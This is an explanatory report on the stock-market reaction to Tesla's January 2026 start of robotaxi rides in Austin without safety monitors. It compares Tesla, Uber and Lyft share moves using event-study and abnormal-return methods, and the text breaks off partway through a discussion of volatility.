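# Market reaction to Tesla's driverless Austin robotaxi announcement

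## What Tesla announced and how to read a share-price move

On 22 January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company had begun giving taxi rides in Austin, Texas, in self-driving cars with no Tesla employee on board. Tesla's shares closed about 4% higher that day. Shares of Uber and Lyft, the two largest American ride-hailing companies, each fell more than 3% during the day and then recovered part of the loss.

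A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Robotaxi, with a capital R, is Tesla's ride service, which opened in Austin in June 2025 with about 10 Model Y cars. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat on every ride, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Tesla calls this employee a safety monitor. In January, Tesla announced that some of the cars would run without a safety monitor.

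### The announcement

Musk announced the drives on X, the social network he owns: "Just started Tesla Robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car." In the same post, he congratulated Tesla's AI team, invited engineers to join it, and mentioned Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. He did not say how many cars were involved.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave more detail in his own post, quoted by the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. He wrote that rides without monitors were open to the public, "starting with a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet". The other cars would keep their monitors, and the ratio of unsupervised to monitored cars would change over time. Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean driving with no person in the car responsible for intervening.

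Tesla did not say how many cars it meant by "a few". Ethan McKenna, who runs the independent Robotaxi Tracker, estimated two or three out of roughly 50 in the area, according to Molla's *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxis are operating without drivers, sending stock higher*. By that estimate, 4% to 6% of the Austin fleet was operating without monitors, and a customer who ordered a ride would most likely still have found an employee in the car. The Drive (2026) reported that chase cars, which were Teslas with staff aboard, followed the unsupervised cars at first.

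Tesla's statements a week later were no broader. In its quarterly update, Tesla said it had removed monitors from customer rides in January "on a limited basis", according to the summary in Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). On the investor call, Musk spoke of "randomly selected paid rides" without a safety driver, and Fortune (2026) noted that the number of such rides was unclear. Musk also mentioned 500 robotaxis, but that figure included cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla employees sit behind the wheel. Tesla had not yet applied for the California permit it would need to test cars there without them, according to a Bloomberg report published in Transport Topics as *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026).

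The rides were also late. In January 2025 Musk told investors to expect "unsupervised, no one in the car" driving in Austin that June, Mathews (2025) reported, but the June rides had safety monitors in the cars. In October he expected "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tesla began testing cars with nobody inside in December, but it carried no customers without a monitor by the end of the year. The January 2026 launch was three weeks later and much smaller than the October forecast. Some of Musk's other forecasts had missed by far more. In July 2025 he thought that half the US population might have access to autonomous Tesla rides by year-end, and he had once promised a million robotaxis by 2020.

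### What the safety monitor did

A monitor sat in the passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. The monitor first checked the rider's identity, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reported that the monitor watched the road during the ride with a finger near a button that would stop the car.

Two incidents from the first days of the service show how this worked. In one, a Robotaxi was turning into a space that a UPS truck was backing into, and the monitor prevented a collision by tapping "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen, as Futurism reported from a rider's video. In the other, the car could not manage a left turn into a parking lot, so the monitor got out in the middle of the road, climbed into the driver's seat and made the turn. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good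 And Little Else* described this episode from a video by the investment firm ARK Invest. When the service began to use highways in September 2025, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat.

Removing this person matters first for the cost of a ride. Driver wages take a large share of ride-hailing revenue, and S&P Global (2026) named escape from them as a main long-term attraction of owning driverless cars. The consultancy 

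BCG (2026) estimates that robotaxi rides in the United States could come down to about 80 cents a kilometre, low enough to undercut taxis and ride-hailing. Tesla could not reach that figure while it paid one employee for every car. In a hypothetical case where a monitor costs $30 an hour and the car completes two rides an hour, the monitor adds $15 to each ride. One person watching ten cars from an office would add $1.50. An employee following in a chase car would add the same $15 plus the cost of a second vehicle, so Tesla would save money only if no chase car followed.

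Removing the monitor also matters as evidence about the software. With a monitor aboard, a ride without a crash may be due to the car or to the monitor, and the near miss with the UPS truck would look like any other safe trip in a count of collisions. A company that removes the monitor accepts the blame for whatever the monitor would have prevented. That is a serious commitment, though limited in scale when it covers only two or three cars. The record with monitors aboard was mixed. Tesla had reported nine crashes in Austin in six months of 2025 according to Transport Topics, or eight according to Claims Journal (2026), which printed a different version of the same Bloomberg story.

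Investors also cared about the software because, if it could run a taxi without a monitor, it might one day run a private car without a driver. According to *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026), Musk has said that the Austin cars are mechanically identical to those customers own, though they run a more advanced version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software. The version on sale in January 2026 required a driver to supervise it, and Tesla counted 1.1 million subscriptions.

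### Waymo on the same day

Austin residents could already take driverless taxis from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo had offered these rides in the Phoenix area since late 2018 and in Austin, through Uber, since 2025. Before opening in Austin, Waymo tested there for six months with a safety driver and six months without one, according to Electrek. Tesla had tested its empty cars for about a month.

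On the same day, 22 January, Waymo opened to the public in Miami, its sixth metropolitan area, with nearly 10,000 people signed up and a service zone of 60 square miles (Waymo, 2026). It reported 127 million miles driven with no human at the wheel, and a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had about 2,500 vehicles in November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Launches Miami Robotaxi Service, Testing at Airport*. That is roughly a thousand times McKenna's estimate for Tesla's unsupervised cars.

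Reports at the time gave Waymo 450,000 paid rides a week, a figure that eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates* (2025) traced to a letter from the investment firm Tiger Global. Waymo (2026) itself claimed "more than 400,000" in February. Tesla was far behind by either figure. Waymo's cars carry laser and radar sensors, while Tesla relies on cameras alone, so investors could learn from the Austin rides whether Tesla's approach might work too.

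### Why prices move on surprises

A share price already reflects what buyers and sellers expect, so news moves it only by the part they did not expect. Suppose an event would add $20 to the value of a share, and investors think it has a 75% chance of happening. The price already includes $15 of that $20. If the event happens, the price rises by the remaining $5, and if it falls through, the price drops by $15. A $5 rise alone therefore doesn't show whether the event was worth $20 and largely expected, or worth $5 and not expected at all.

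Profit announcements give a cleaner test than robotaxi announcements of the idea that share prices respond to surprises. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, compared 600 quarterly profit announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index with analysts' average forecasts. After he removed the effect of the wider market, shares gained an average of 0.965% on announcement day when profits beat the forecast by more than 2.5%, and lost an average of 0.679% when profits fell short by more than 2.5%. When profits were close to the forecast, the shares barely moved, however good or bad the profits were. The companies with good news had also gained about 1% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, about as much as on the day itself, so some of the news was already in the price.

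MacKinlay warns that his method works poorly for events that investors partly anticipate. For example, when legislators debate a change in regulation for months, prices adjust gradually, so no single day shows the whole effect. Investors could also partly foresee Tesla's announcement. Musk had promised it for a year, the empty test cars had been on the road since December, and the bank Morgan Stanley had discussed the removal of safety drivers the day before. But investors who had stopped believing Musk after the missed deadlines had more to be surprised by.

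### Separating the news from the market

Shares also rise and fall together, for reasons that have nothing to do with any one company. The usual correction is the market model, which predicts a share's return (its percentage change in price, plus any dividend) from the return of the whole market. The part left over is the abnormal return:

**abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)**

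Beta measures how far the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. An analyst estimates both by fitting a straight line to past returns, for example over the 120 trading days before the event, and leaves out the event so that it doesn't distort the estimates.

A hypothetical company has an alpha of 0.1% and a beta of 1.5. On the day of an announcement, the market rises 1% and the company's share price rises 3%. The model predicts a rise of 0.1% + 1.5 × 1% = 1.6%, so the abnormal return is 3% − 1.6% = 1.4%. More than half of the rise would have been expected that day without the announcement.

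Whether 1.4% is a large move depends on how much the share price varies on ordinary days. If the standard deviation of its abnormal returns (a measure of their typical size) is 2%, a move of 1.4% is unremarkable. The usual statistical test, which accepts a false alarm one time in twenty, would require an abnormal return of more than about 3.9% in either direction. Researchers get round this by averaging over many events, so that the random movements largely cancel. The Austin announcement is only one event, and MacKinlay writes that "tests with one event observation are not likely to be useful".

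A large abnormal return would not by itself identify its cause, because it includes the effect of everything that influenced the company's share price that day apart from the market's general movement. The online textbook chapter *Event Studies* therefore treats it as a description of what happened to the price. Linking it to a particular piece of news requires further evidence, such as the minute at which the price began to move.

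### Terms for prices and values

An intraday move is a price change measured during the trading day, usually against the previous day's close. A closing move is the change from one day's final price to the next. The falls of more than 3% in Uber and Lyft were intraday moves and Tesla's gain of about 4% was a closing move, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Intraday prices can link a reaction more closely to a piece of news, while by the close investors have had some hours to reconsider.

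Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Tesla had 3,752,431,984 shares on 23 January 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. At an illustrative price of $400 a share, the company would be worth about $1.5 trillion, and a 4% rise would add about $60 billion.

The forward price-earnings ratio divides the share price by the profit per share expected for the coming year. A $400 share with an expected profit of $2 has a ratio of 200, which makes sense only if investors expect much larger profits later. A price target is the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually within a year. Analysts often build one from a sum-of-the-parts valuation, in which they value each business separately and add the results. A target for Tesla can therefore include billions of dollars for a taxi service that has barely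 begun.

<!-- Editor: delete the stray empty marker before "BCG (2026)" in the paragraph on the cost of a ride. -->

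## How shares moved on earlier robotaxi news, October 2024 to mid-January 2026

Shares of Tesla, Uber and Lyft had all moved sharply on robotaxi news before 22 January 2026. Four earlier trading days provide a comparison. One followed a disappointing product show in October 2024, two followed progress in Austin in June and December 2025, and one followed an announcement by the chipmaker Nvidia in January 2026.

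Many press reports of these share moves give mid-session prices, so closing prices make for a fairer comparison. On 11 October 2024, for example, *Uber and Lyft are the big winners from Tesla's underwhelming Cybercab reveal* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported Uber up 8% in the early afternoon, but the stock closed up almost 11%.

### The Cybercab unveiling, 11 October 2024

In the spring of 2024, Musk said Tesla would show its first robotaxi on 8 August. By 10 July, Tesla's shares had risen for 11 trading days in a row, adding more than $257 billion in market value, partly on hopes for the event. The next day Hull and Ludlow (2024), in *Tesla walks back Robotaxi reveal, sending its stock plummeting*, reported that Tesla had postponed the event until October. Tesla closed 8.4% lower, Uber 6.1% higher and Lyft 4.6% higher. Uber's shares then slumped in early August and mid-September, which NBC Boston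 attributed to excitement about the coming event.

Musk finally presented the Cybercab on the evening of 10 October, at the Warner Bros. studios in Los Angeles. Tesla showed 20 of the two-seat cars, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Musk promised a price under $30,000, running costs of 20 cents a mile and production from 2026. He also said he expected some Teslas in Texas and California to drive unsupervised during 2025.

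Investors had wanted evidence and dates. Tesla gave no update on FSD's progress and said nothing about the cheaper car it planned to launch in early 2025, The National (2024) reported. Guests rode around a closed film set, and Wells Fargo analysts likened the experience to "a slow & short amusement park ride", according to *Elon Musk’s robotaxi event proves a flop, driving Tesla shares down 7%* (McKenna, 2024). Waymo was by then giving 100,000 rides a week in large cities.

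Tesla shares fell 8.8% to close at $217.80 on 11 October, reducing the company's market value by about $65 billion. Uber rose 10.8%, Lyft 9.6% and the S&P 500 0.6%.

Some analysts had predicted that investors would "sell the news", buying before the event and selling after it. The absence of a cheap car probably contributed to Tesla's fall too. Vijay Marolia, who runs investments at Regal Point Capital, told The National that the market had expected details of one, so part of the fall may have had nothing to do with robotaxis. But the missing car does little to explain why Uber and Lyft rose. John Colantuoni, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, called the event "a best-case outcome for Uber".

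Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo told Rogelberg that Tesla's threat to ride-hailing would stay abstract until there was real evidence of a launch. He added that it would mean much more if Tesla named a city and a launch date.

### The Austin launch, 23 June 2025

In 2025, Tesla named Austin as the city. *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that by 11 June Musk had named 22 June as the tentative date for public rides. The 22nd was a Sunday, so investors could first trade on the result on Monday 23 June.

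At launch, Tesla carried only invited riders, mostly fans of the company, around a small part of Austin for $4.20 a trip. Fortune reported that a photograph of Tesla's control room showed a count of 112 rides and 499 miles. One car briefly drove in a lane meant for oncoming traffic, but none crashed.

*Tesla (TSLA) Soars 8.23% on Successful Robotaxi Launch* (Ballesteros, 2025) reported that Tesla shares closed 8.2% higher on Monday, at $348.68. Premarket prices had pointed to a gain of only 1.7%. Quartz's *Tesla finally launched its robotaxis. Here's Wall Street's reaction so far* reported that Tom Narayan of RBC Capital Markets found the investors he spoke to "mostly neutral", and that Joseph Spak of UBS wrote that the robotaxi opportunity was "already priced into shares".

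The wider market accounts for some of Tesla's gain. The S&P 500 rose 0.96% to 6,025.17, a close calculated from the next day's figures in Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). In *US STOCKS-Wall St ends higher as rate cut hopes offset fears*, Culp attributed the rise to hopes of lower interest rates. If Tesla's beta was 2, the market's rise would explain about 1.9 percentage points of Tesla's gain and leave 6.3 unexplained.

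Such a large gain is hard to reconcile with Spak's view that the share price already reflected the launch. A likely explanation is that investors knew the date but not how the launch would go. Tesla could have postponed again, as it had in 2024, or a car could have crashed while its passengers were filming. Ronald Jewsikow of the investment firm Guggenheim, who still advised clients to sell Tesla, wrote that "uneventful is a good outcome".

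Lyft did not fall on Tesla's success. It closed at $14.95, up 2.9% from Friday's $14.53, according to Stocknear's *Lyft Inc. (LYFT)* (2025).

### Tests with empty cars, 15 December 2025

Six months later, on Sunday 14 December, an X user posted a video of a Model Y driving through Austin with nobody inside, and Musk replied, "Testing is underway with no occupants in the car." Teslarati (2025) reported that observers had spotted two such cars. Tesla had 31 robotaxis in Austin at the time, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025), and customers who ordered one that weekend still rode with an employee as safety monitor.

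A week before the tests, Musk had said that Tesla would remove the monitors "within the next three weeks". The company could hardly do that without testing empty cars first, so the tests can't have been a complete surprise. But Musk had missed such dates before, and the video was the first visible sign that Tesla might meet this one.

On Monday, Tesla's shares rose as much as 4.9%, to $481.37, their highest price in nearly a year, according to Reuters' *Tesla shares jump as Musk confirms driverless robotaxi testing* (2025). That was an intraday high, and the gain at the close was smaller. The S&P 500 slipped 0.2% that day, and technology shares fell more, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025).

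Lyft fell 6.1% to close at $19.12, according to Stock Alarm's *Lyft, Inc* page. Barchart's *Why Lyft (LYFT) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* reported a close of $19.07, down 6.4%, and attributed the drop to Tesla's tests. Uber fell 3.8% to $81.86, according to Stock Alarm's *Uber Technologies, Inc* page.

The same day, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and 21 states escalated their case against Uber over its billing practices (MarketXLS, 2025). Lyft's fall is therefore better evidence of how investors saw the tests, although Scott Devitt, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, also cited Waymo's growing efforts as a concern.

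A few days before the news of Tesla's empty cars, Uber and Lyft shares had fallen even more after an announcement by Waymo. On 10 December, Waymo said it had provided more than 14 million trips so far in 2025, over three times as many as the year before, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). Uber closed 5.5% lower that day and Lyft 6.7% lower.

### Nvidia's system for other carmakers, 6 January 2026

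On 5 January 2026, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, Nvidia presented Alpamayo, a family of open-source AI models for self-driving cars. Any carmaker could build on them, and Mercedes planned to put the technology on the road within three months. Until then, investors had regarded Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in a field where many other companies had failed. Tesla had made no announcement and its cars had not changed, but its system would be worth less if every carmaker could buy one that worked.

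Tesla fell 4.1% to close at $432.96 on Tuesday 6 January, while Uber rose 5.95% to $85.54, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 0.6%. Lyft gained 3.7% to $19.86, roughly recovering its 3.2% loss from the day before. Benzinga's *UBER Stock Surges 6% After Nvidia's Alpamayo Reveal* (2026) reported that Gary Black, a money manager at The Future Fund, argued that Nvidia had removed the risk of Tesla and Waymo shutting Uber out of self-driving.

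Nvidia's system may not have been the only reason Tesla's shares fell. Hyundai's robot maker, Boston Dynamics, had just unveiled a new humanoid robot that could compete with Tesla's Optimus, and daily prices can't separate the effects of the two announcements. Uber's rise fits the self-driving explanation better, because Uber makes no robots.

### The four days compared

| Trading day | News | Tesla | Uber | Lyft | S&P 500 |
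|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | Cybercab unveiling | −8.8% | +10.8% | +9.6% | +0.6% |
| 23 June 2025 | Austin launch with monitors | +8.2% | n/a | +2.9% | +1.0% |
| 15 December 2025 | Tests with empty cars | +4.9% (day's high) | −3.8% | −6.1% | −0.2% |
| 6 January 2026 | Nvidia's self-driving system | −4.1% | +5.95% | +3.7% | +0.6% |

On three of the four days, Tesla's shares moved in the opposite direction to those of the two ride-hailing companies. Broad market moves can't explain this, since they were less than 1% each time and would normally push all three shares in the same direction.

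Conor Cunningham, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, found the same pattern in a longer list of 10 pieces of robotaxi news from April 2022 to January 2026. Tesla and Uber shares moved in opposite directions after eight of them, according to Root (2026), in *Uber Surges on Robo-Taxi Optimism as Tesla Slips*. If the two shares were as likely to move in opposite directions as together, the chance of eight or more opposite moves would be about 5%. Shares usually rise and fall together, which makes such a count even less likely. But Cunningham chose which days to count, and an analyst is more likely to remember a day when the two shares moved sharply apart.

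The exception in the table is June 2025, when Lyft rose along with Tesla, but it is a weak one. With a beta of 2, Lyft would have gained about 1.9% from the market alone. That leaves one percentage point, and Lyft often moves by far more than that for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. Investors may have seen little threat in a dozen or so cars that still had employees inside. Lyft fell in December, when investors could see cars with nobody inside.

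The size of the moves is harder to interpret than their direction. Barchart counted 28 days in the year to mid-December on which Lyft moved more than 5%, or about one trading day in nine. On 20 November 2025, both Uber and Lyft closed almost 7% lower when a rally in technology shares collapsed over doubts about interest rates. A 6% fall in Lyft is therefore not unusual, even when news seems to explain it.

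Tesla's gains and losses also followed investors' expectations rather than its technical progress. Its largest loss came after the 2024 event, where it showed more hardware than ever before, but investors had hoped for more than a demonstration on a film set. Its largest gain came after the 2025 launch, which still relied on monitors but had a better first day than investors had feared.

Tesla and Uber shares moved in opposite directions on some days, but both rose over the longer term. Root noted that Tesla had gained about 32% since April 2022 and Uber 160%, compared with 55% for the S&P 500.

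### What investors already expected by 21 January

Tesla's share price had long reflected hopes for robotaxis. In June 2025, RBC Capital Markets attributed 60% of its valuation of the company to them. In December, Reuters tied much of Tesla's $1.53 trillion market value to optimism about autonomous driving and humanoid robots, although Tesla still earned most of its revenue and profit from selling cars.

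Investors also had reasons to expect Tesla to remove the monitors. Musk had been promising unsupervised driving in Texas since the Cybercab event, although each missed date gave investors reason to doubt the next. The December tests were more persuasive because anyone in Austin could see the cars. They also showed that Tesla had begun the last stage before carrying passengers without a monitor.

Prediction markets offer a rough measure of these expectations. Traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens by a given date, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. On 26 December 2025, prices on Polymarket implied a 70% chance that unsupervised FSD would be available by the end of March 2026 and a 78% chance by the end of June, according to *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Could Hit the Brakes on Uber, Lyft Growth* (Ponsi, 2025). Prices on Kalshi, a competing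 market, implied an 80% chance by June.

These odds suggest that many people expected something like the 22 January announcement within months, though they don't apply to it directly. Ponsi was writing about software for Tesla's customers, and releasing it to private owners is a much bigger step than taking the monitors out of a few taxis. Someone who gave the bigger step a 70% chance by March would probably have thought the smaller one even more likely. But the people who bet on Tesla's software may well be more enthusiastic about it than the average shareholder, and the odds date from before Musk missed his year-end deadline.

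A widely expected event should move a share price less because the price already includes most of its value. Suppose that rides without monitors are worth $50 a share to Tesla and that the shares trade at $400. If investors had given the rides a 20% chance, the shares would gain $40, or 10%, when they began, but if investors had given them a 70% chance, the gain would be only $15, or less than 4%.

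The gain can also arrive in stages. If the December tests raised the chance from 50% to 70%, the shares would have gained $10 in December and would gain the other $15 in January. Anyone who looked only at January would miss the $10, which is two-fifths of the reaction to the removal of the monitors, and the $25 already in the price before the tests.

When investors are sure that an event will happen and unsure only of the date, there is even less left to gain. If they expect it at the end of March and it happens on 22 January, it is about ten weeks early. At a discount rate of 10% a year (the return investors demand for waiting), this makes a $50 benefit worth about 90 cents more.

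Ride-hailing shares had fallen in the meantime. Lyft closed at $20.37 on the last trading day before the news of the empty cars and at $18.49 on 21 January, a loss of 9%. Some of that may reflect the expectation that Tesla would soon carry passengers without monitors, in which case Lyft's shareholders bore part of their loss before Musk's announcement.

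## The trading day of 22 January 2026

American shares had already swung sharply that week. On Tuesday 20 January, the S&P 500 fell 2.06% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 2.39%, according to Zacks Equity Research's *Uber Technologies (UBER) Stock Moves -1.33%* (2026). President Donald Trump had threatened European allies with tariffs as leverage to seize Greenland. On Wednesday he dropped the threat and said a deal was in sight. The S&P 500 then made its biggest daily gain in two months, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends up as investors buoyed by tariff relief, upbeat data*.

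Tesla's shares followed the same pattern with larger swings. On Tuesday they fell to $423.64, a seven-week low and 13% below their price four weeks earlier, according to Trading Economics' *Tesla Stock Price Hits 7-week Low* (2026). Options Analysis Suite's *TSLA Options History* (2026) lists a daily price that is usually within a dollar or two of the official close. By that measure, the shares rose 3.1%, from $418.73 on Tuesday to $431.80 on Wednesday.

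The market's recovery could account for nearly all of the rise in Tesla's shares on Wednesday. Even after a further gain on Thursday, the S&P 500 stood below its level before Tuesday's fall, so it must have gained less than 1.6% on Wednesday. With a beta of 2, a market gain of 1.5% would lift Tesla by about 3%. Tesla's shares were already rising when Thursday's trading began, for reasons unconnected with robotaxis.

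### From Davos to the close

Relief over tariffs continued on Thursday, and new economic data helped. Consumer spending had grown solidly in October and November, new unemployment claims had risen less than economists expected, and the government put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.4%. Lyft opened 0.7% above Wednesday's close.

Musk spoke that day at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He said self-driving was "essentially a solved problem at this point". *Tesla Starts Driverless Robotaxi In Austin* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that he also hoped European regulators would approve the supervised version of FSD the following month, with China on a similar schedule.

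Musk posted about the Austin rides later, on Thursday afternoon. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) is time-stamped 2:38 p.m. New York time, and the fuller version of the story in Transport Topics gives Tesla's share price as of 2:30 p.m., so he must have posted between noon and 2:30 p.m. Ashok Elluswamy's post about "a few unsupervised vehicles" followed shortly after.

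By 2:30 p.m., Tesla shares had risen as much as 4%. Uber and Lyft had each fallen more than 3% before they began to recover. Tesla closed at $449.36, up 4.15%. Asianet Newsable reported that it was the stock's best day in two months.

Tesla's shares held Thursday's gain through Friday. They traded at $451.65 after hours on Thursday and closed on Friday at $449.06, only 30 cents below Thursday's close, according to AlphaQuery's *Tesla, Inc. (TSLA)*. By then, investors had had time to learn about the chase cars. A video that Tesla reposted on X showed cars with people inside following the Robotaxis, and Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) argued on Thursday that the company had merely moved the monitor into another car. Either investors already knew about the chase cars by Thursday's close, or the news didn't change what they thought the shares were worth.

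### Why the reported gains differ

News outlets gave several figures for Tesla's rise, all measured against Wednesday's close. That close was about $431.45, calculated from a 4.15% rise to $449.36 on Thursday.

Molla reported a 3.5% gain while the market was still open, after both Musk and Elluswamy had posted. Bloomberg's "as much as 4%" was the session high at 2:30 p.m. Shaikh gave the closing gain as 4.15%, Asianet Newsable rounded it to 4%, and CBT News' *Tesla begins limited driverless Robotaxi service in Austin* rounded it to 4.2%.

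| Reported gain | Approximate price | When | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | $446.55 | After the posts, during trading | Molla |
| "As much as 4%" | $448.71 | Session high as of 2:30 p.m. | Transport Topics |
| 4% | $449.36 | Close, rounded down | Asianet Newsable |
| 4.15% | $449.36 | Close | Shaikh |
| 4.2% | $449.36 | Close, rounded up | CBT News |

A 3.9% gain would put the price at about $448.28, roughly a dollar below the close, so anyone who quotes 3.9% is probably using a price from during the session.

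Tesla shares closed slightly above the 4% gain they had reached by 2:30 p.m., so investors did not sell them back down after another hour and a half to consider the news.

### How much of the rise came before the post

Some outlets attributed the whole rise to the announcement. Electrek wrote that the stock "immediately jumped over 4% on the news", and Shaikh wrote that it had rallied by more than 4% since Tesla shared the news. These claims could be right only if the stock was trading at about Wednesday's closing price just before Musk posted.

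Tesla's shares were already trading higher when Musk posted the announcement. Molla, writing during the session, described them as "extending" their gains after the post. Bloomberg reported that they climbed to a new high for the session, which also fits an earlier rise. The 4.15% gain therefore includes some gain from before the announcement, but neither Molla nor Bloomberg gave the price just before the post.

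How much of the day's rise the announcement could explain depends on that missing price. If Tesla had been up 1% before the post, the shares would have gained about another 3.1% afterwards to reach $449.36, and the announcement could explain most of the rise. If they had been up 3%, they would have gained only about 1.1% afterwards to reach the same price, and the announcement could explain only about a quarter of the rise.

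The first path looks more likely. If Tesla's stock had responded to the market as it usually does, it would have risen about 1% by the end of the day. To be up 3% by early afternoon, it would have needed some other good news. Musk's remarks in Davos might have provided that, so the second path remains possible.

### Uber and Lyft

Lyft shares closed at $18.49 on Wednesday. On Thursday they opened at $18.62, traded between $17.81 and $18.99, and closed at $18.20, according to Stock Alarm. They were down 3.7% at their lowest and 1.6% at the close, so they recovered a little more than half of the loss.

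Measuring from Wednesday's close overstates Tesla's reaction to Musk's post, because it includes the gain from before the post, but it probably understates Lyft's. Lyft probably reached its high before the post, because the wider market was rising and there was less bad news for ride-hailing companies. If so, it fell 6.2% from its high to its low, compared with the 3.7% measured from Wednesday's close.

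Trading in Lyft was also heavy. About 18.2 million shares changed hands, 57% more than on Wednesday and the most since 15 December, when investors reacted to Tesla's tests with empty cars. Lyft's recovery on Thursday afternoon did not last. The stock fell another 1.6% on Friday to $17.90, after trading as low as $17.51.

Uber closed on Thursday at $82.56, calculated from the Friday close of $82.31 and 25-cent loss that day listed by Trendlyne, a market-data site. That was 1.4% below Tuesday's close of $83.72, while the S&P 500 rose on both Wednesday and Thursday. If Uber ended Wednesday close to Tuesday's price, it too had recovered about half of a 3% fall by Thursday's close.

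| | Wednesday close | Thursday close | Change on Thursday | Friday close | Change on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $431.45 | $449.36 | +4.15% | $449.06 | −0.1% |
| Uber | n/a | $82.56 | n/a | $82.31 | −0.3% |
| Lyft | $18.49 | $18.20 | −1.6% | $17.90 | −1.6% |
| S&P 500 | 6,875.62 | 6,913.35 | +0.55% | n/a | n/a |

These losses are more notable because the market rose. With a beta of 2, Lyft would have gained 1.1% on Thursday from the market alone, so its abnormal return was about −2.7%. AlphaPilot, another market-data site, gives Uber a beta of 1.2, which implies a gain of about 0.7% from the market. Waymo opened its Miami service to the public the same day, so Tesla's announcement was not the only robotaxi news that could have worried Uber's and Lyft's shareholders.

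### Other reasons for Tesla's rise

The tariff relief affected almost every company. The S&P 500 closed 0.55% higher and the Nasdaq 0.91% higher, according to CommBank's *Wall St investors buoyed by tariff relief* (2026), and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, closed at a record. Reuters reported that all seven of the largest technology companies rose, led by Meta and Tesla. Meta has no robotaxi business, so investors had other reasons to buy large technology shares that day.

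Musk's remarks in Davos are harder to separate from the announcement because they were about the same technology. His claim that self-driving was "solved" probably mattered little by itself, because he had often made similar claims. His hope for European approval was more specific. Approval would let Tesla sell supervised FSD to car owners in a large new market, even if it never ran a taxi there without a monitor.

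But investors could already have known about the European timetable. Tesla and RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, had both confirmed that they were aiming for February, according to Shaikh. The similar date for China may have surprised investors more, though Musk said only that he hoped for it.

Lemonade, an American insurer, had also begun offering car insurance that charged up to 50% less for miles driven with FSD. Asianet Newsable reported that Morgan Stanley saw the offer as an endorsement of Tesla's technology by the insurance industry. A discount is stronger evidence than praise, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates how often a car will crash. It is still weak evidence about driverless taxis, because customers had to supervise FSD.

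Morgan Stanley discussed the insurance offer in a note that also covered the removal of safety drivers in Austin. If this was the note that Molla dated to Wednesday, investors knew about Lemonade's discounts before Thursday's trading began. The offer might then have contributed to Wednesday's rise but would have had less effect on Thursday's.

Tesla was also due to report its quarterly results the following Wednesday. The upcoming report may have led some investors to buy shares, but it could just as well have discouraged them. On Stocktwits, a social network for investors, one user expected the results to be "terrible".

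### Subtracting the market's rise

The market model can remove at least the market-wide effect of the tariff relief and the economic data. For Tesla's beta, 2 is a reasonable round figure, if slightly high. Google Finance gave 1.92 in early October 2026 (*Tesla Inc*) and 1.74 in late November. Both estimates date from long after the announcement, so they are only a rough check.

With a beta of 2, the calculation has two steps:

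- **Expected rise:** 2 × 0.55% = 1.1%
- **Abnormal return:** 4.15% − 1.1% = 3.05%, or about 3.1%

This leaves out alpha, which hardly matters for Tesla. The shares had risen 8% over the previous 12 months, or about 0.03% per trading day before adjusting for the market.

The choice of beta has little effect on the abnormal return, which is 3.1% with a beta of 1.92 and 3.2% with a beta of 1.74. The choice of index matters more, because technology shares did better than the market as a whole. If Tesla tends to move 1.5% when the Nasdaq moves 1%, the Nasdaq's rise explains about 1.4 percentage points of Tesla's gain and leaves an abnormal return of 2.8%. If Tesla tends to move 2%, the Nasdaq's rise explains 1.8 points and leaves about 2.3%.

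Between a quarter and almost half of Tesla's rise would therefore have been expected from the market alone. The remaining 2.3 to 3.2 percentage points include the effects of the Austin announcement, the remarks in Davos, any other news about Tesla and random variation. The same method left 6.3 points unexplained after the Austin launch in June 2025.

Beta is an average, so Tesla's response to any one market rise can differ from what beta implies. Shares that fall most in a scare may also rise most when it passes, and Tesla had lost almost 5% on Tuesday. Returns over the whole week help to distinguish such a rebound from other causes. From the previous Friday to Thursday's close, Tesla gained about 2%, while the S&P 500 was still slightly down. A simple rebound would have left Tesla slightly down as well, so something else probably lifted the shares.

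### How unusual the move was

Tesla's share price often moves by several per cent in a day. AlphaQuery put its volatility over the previous 150 trading days at 45.75% a year. Volatility is the standard deviation of a share's returns. To turn an annual figure into a daily one, analysts divide it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, about 252:

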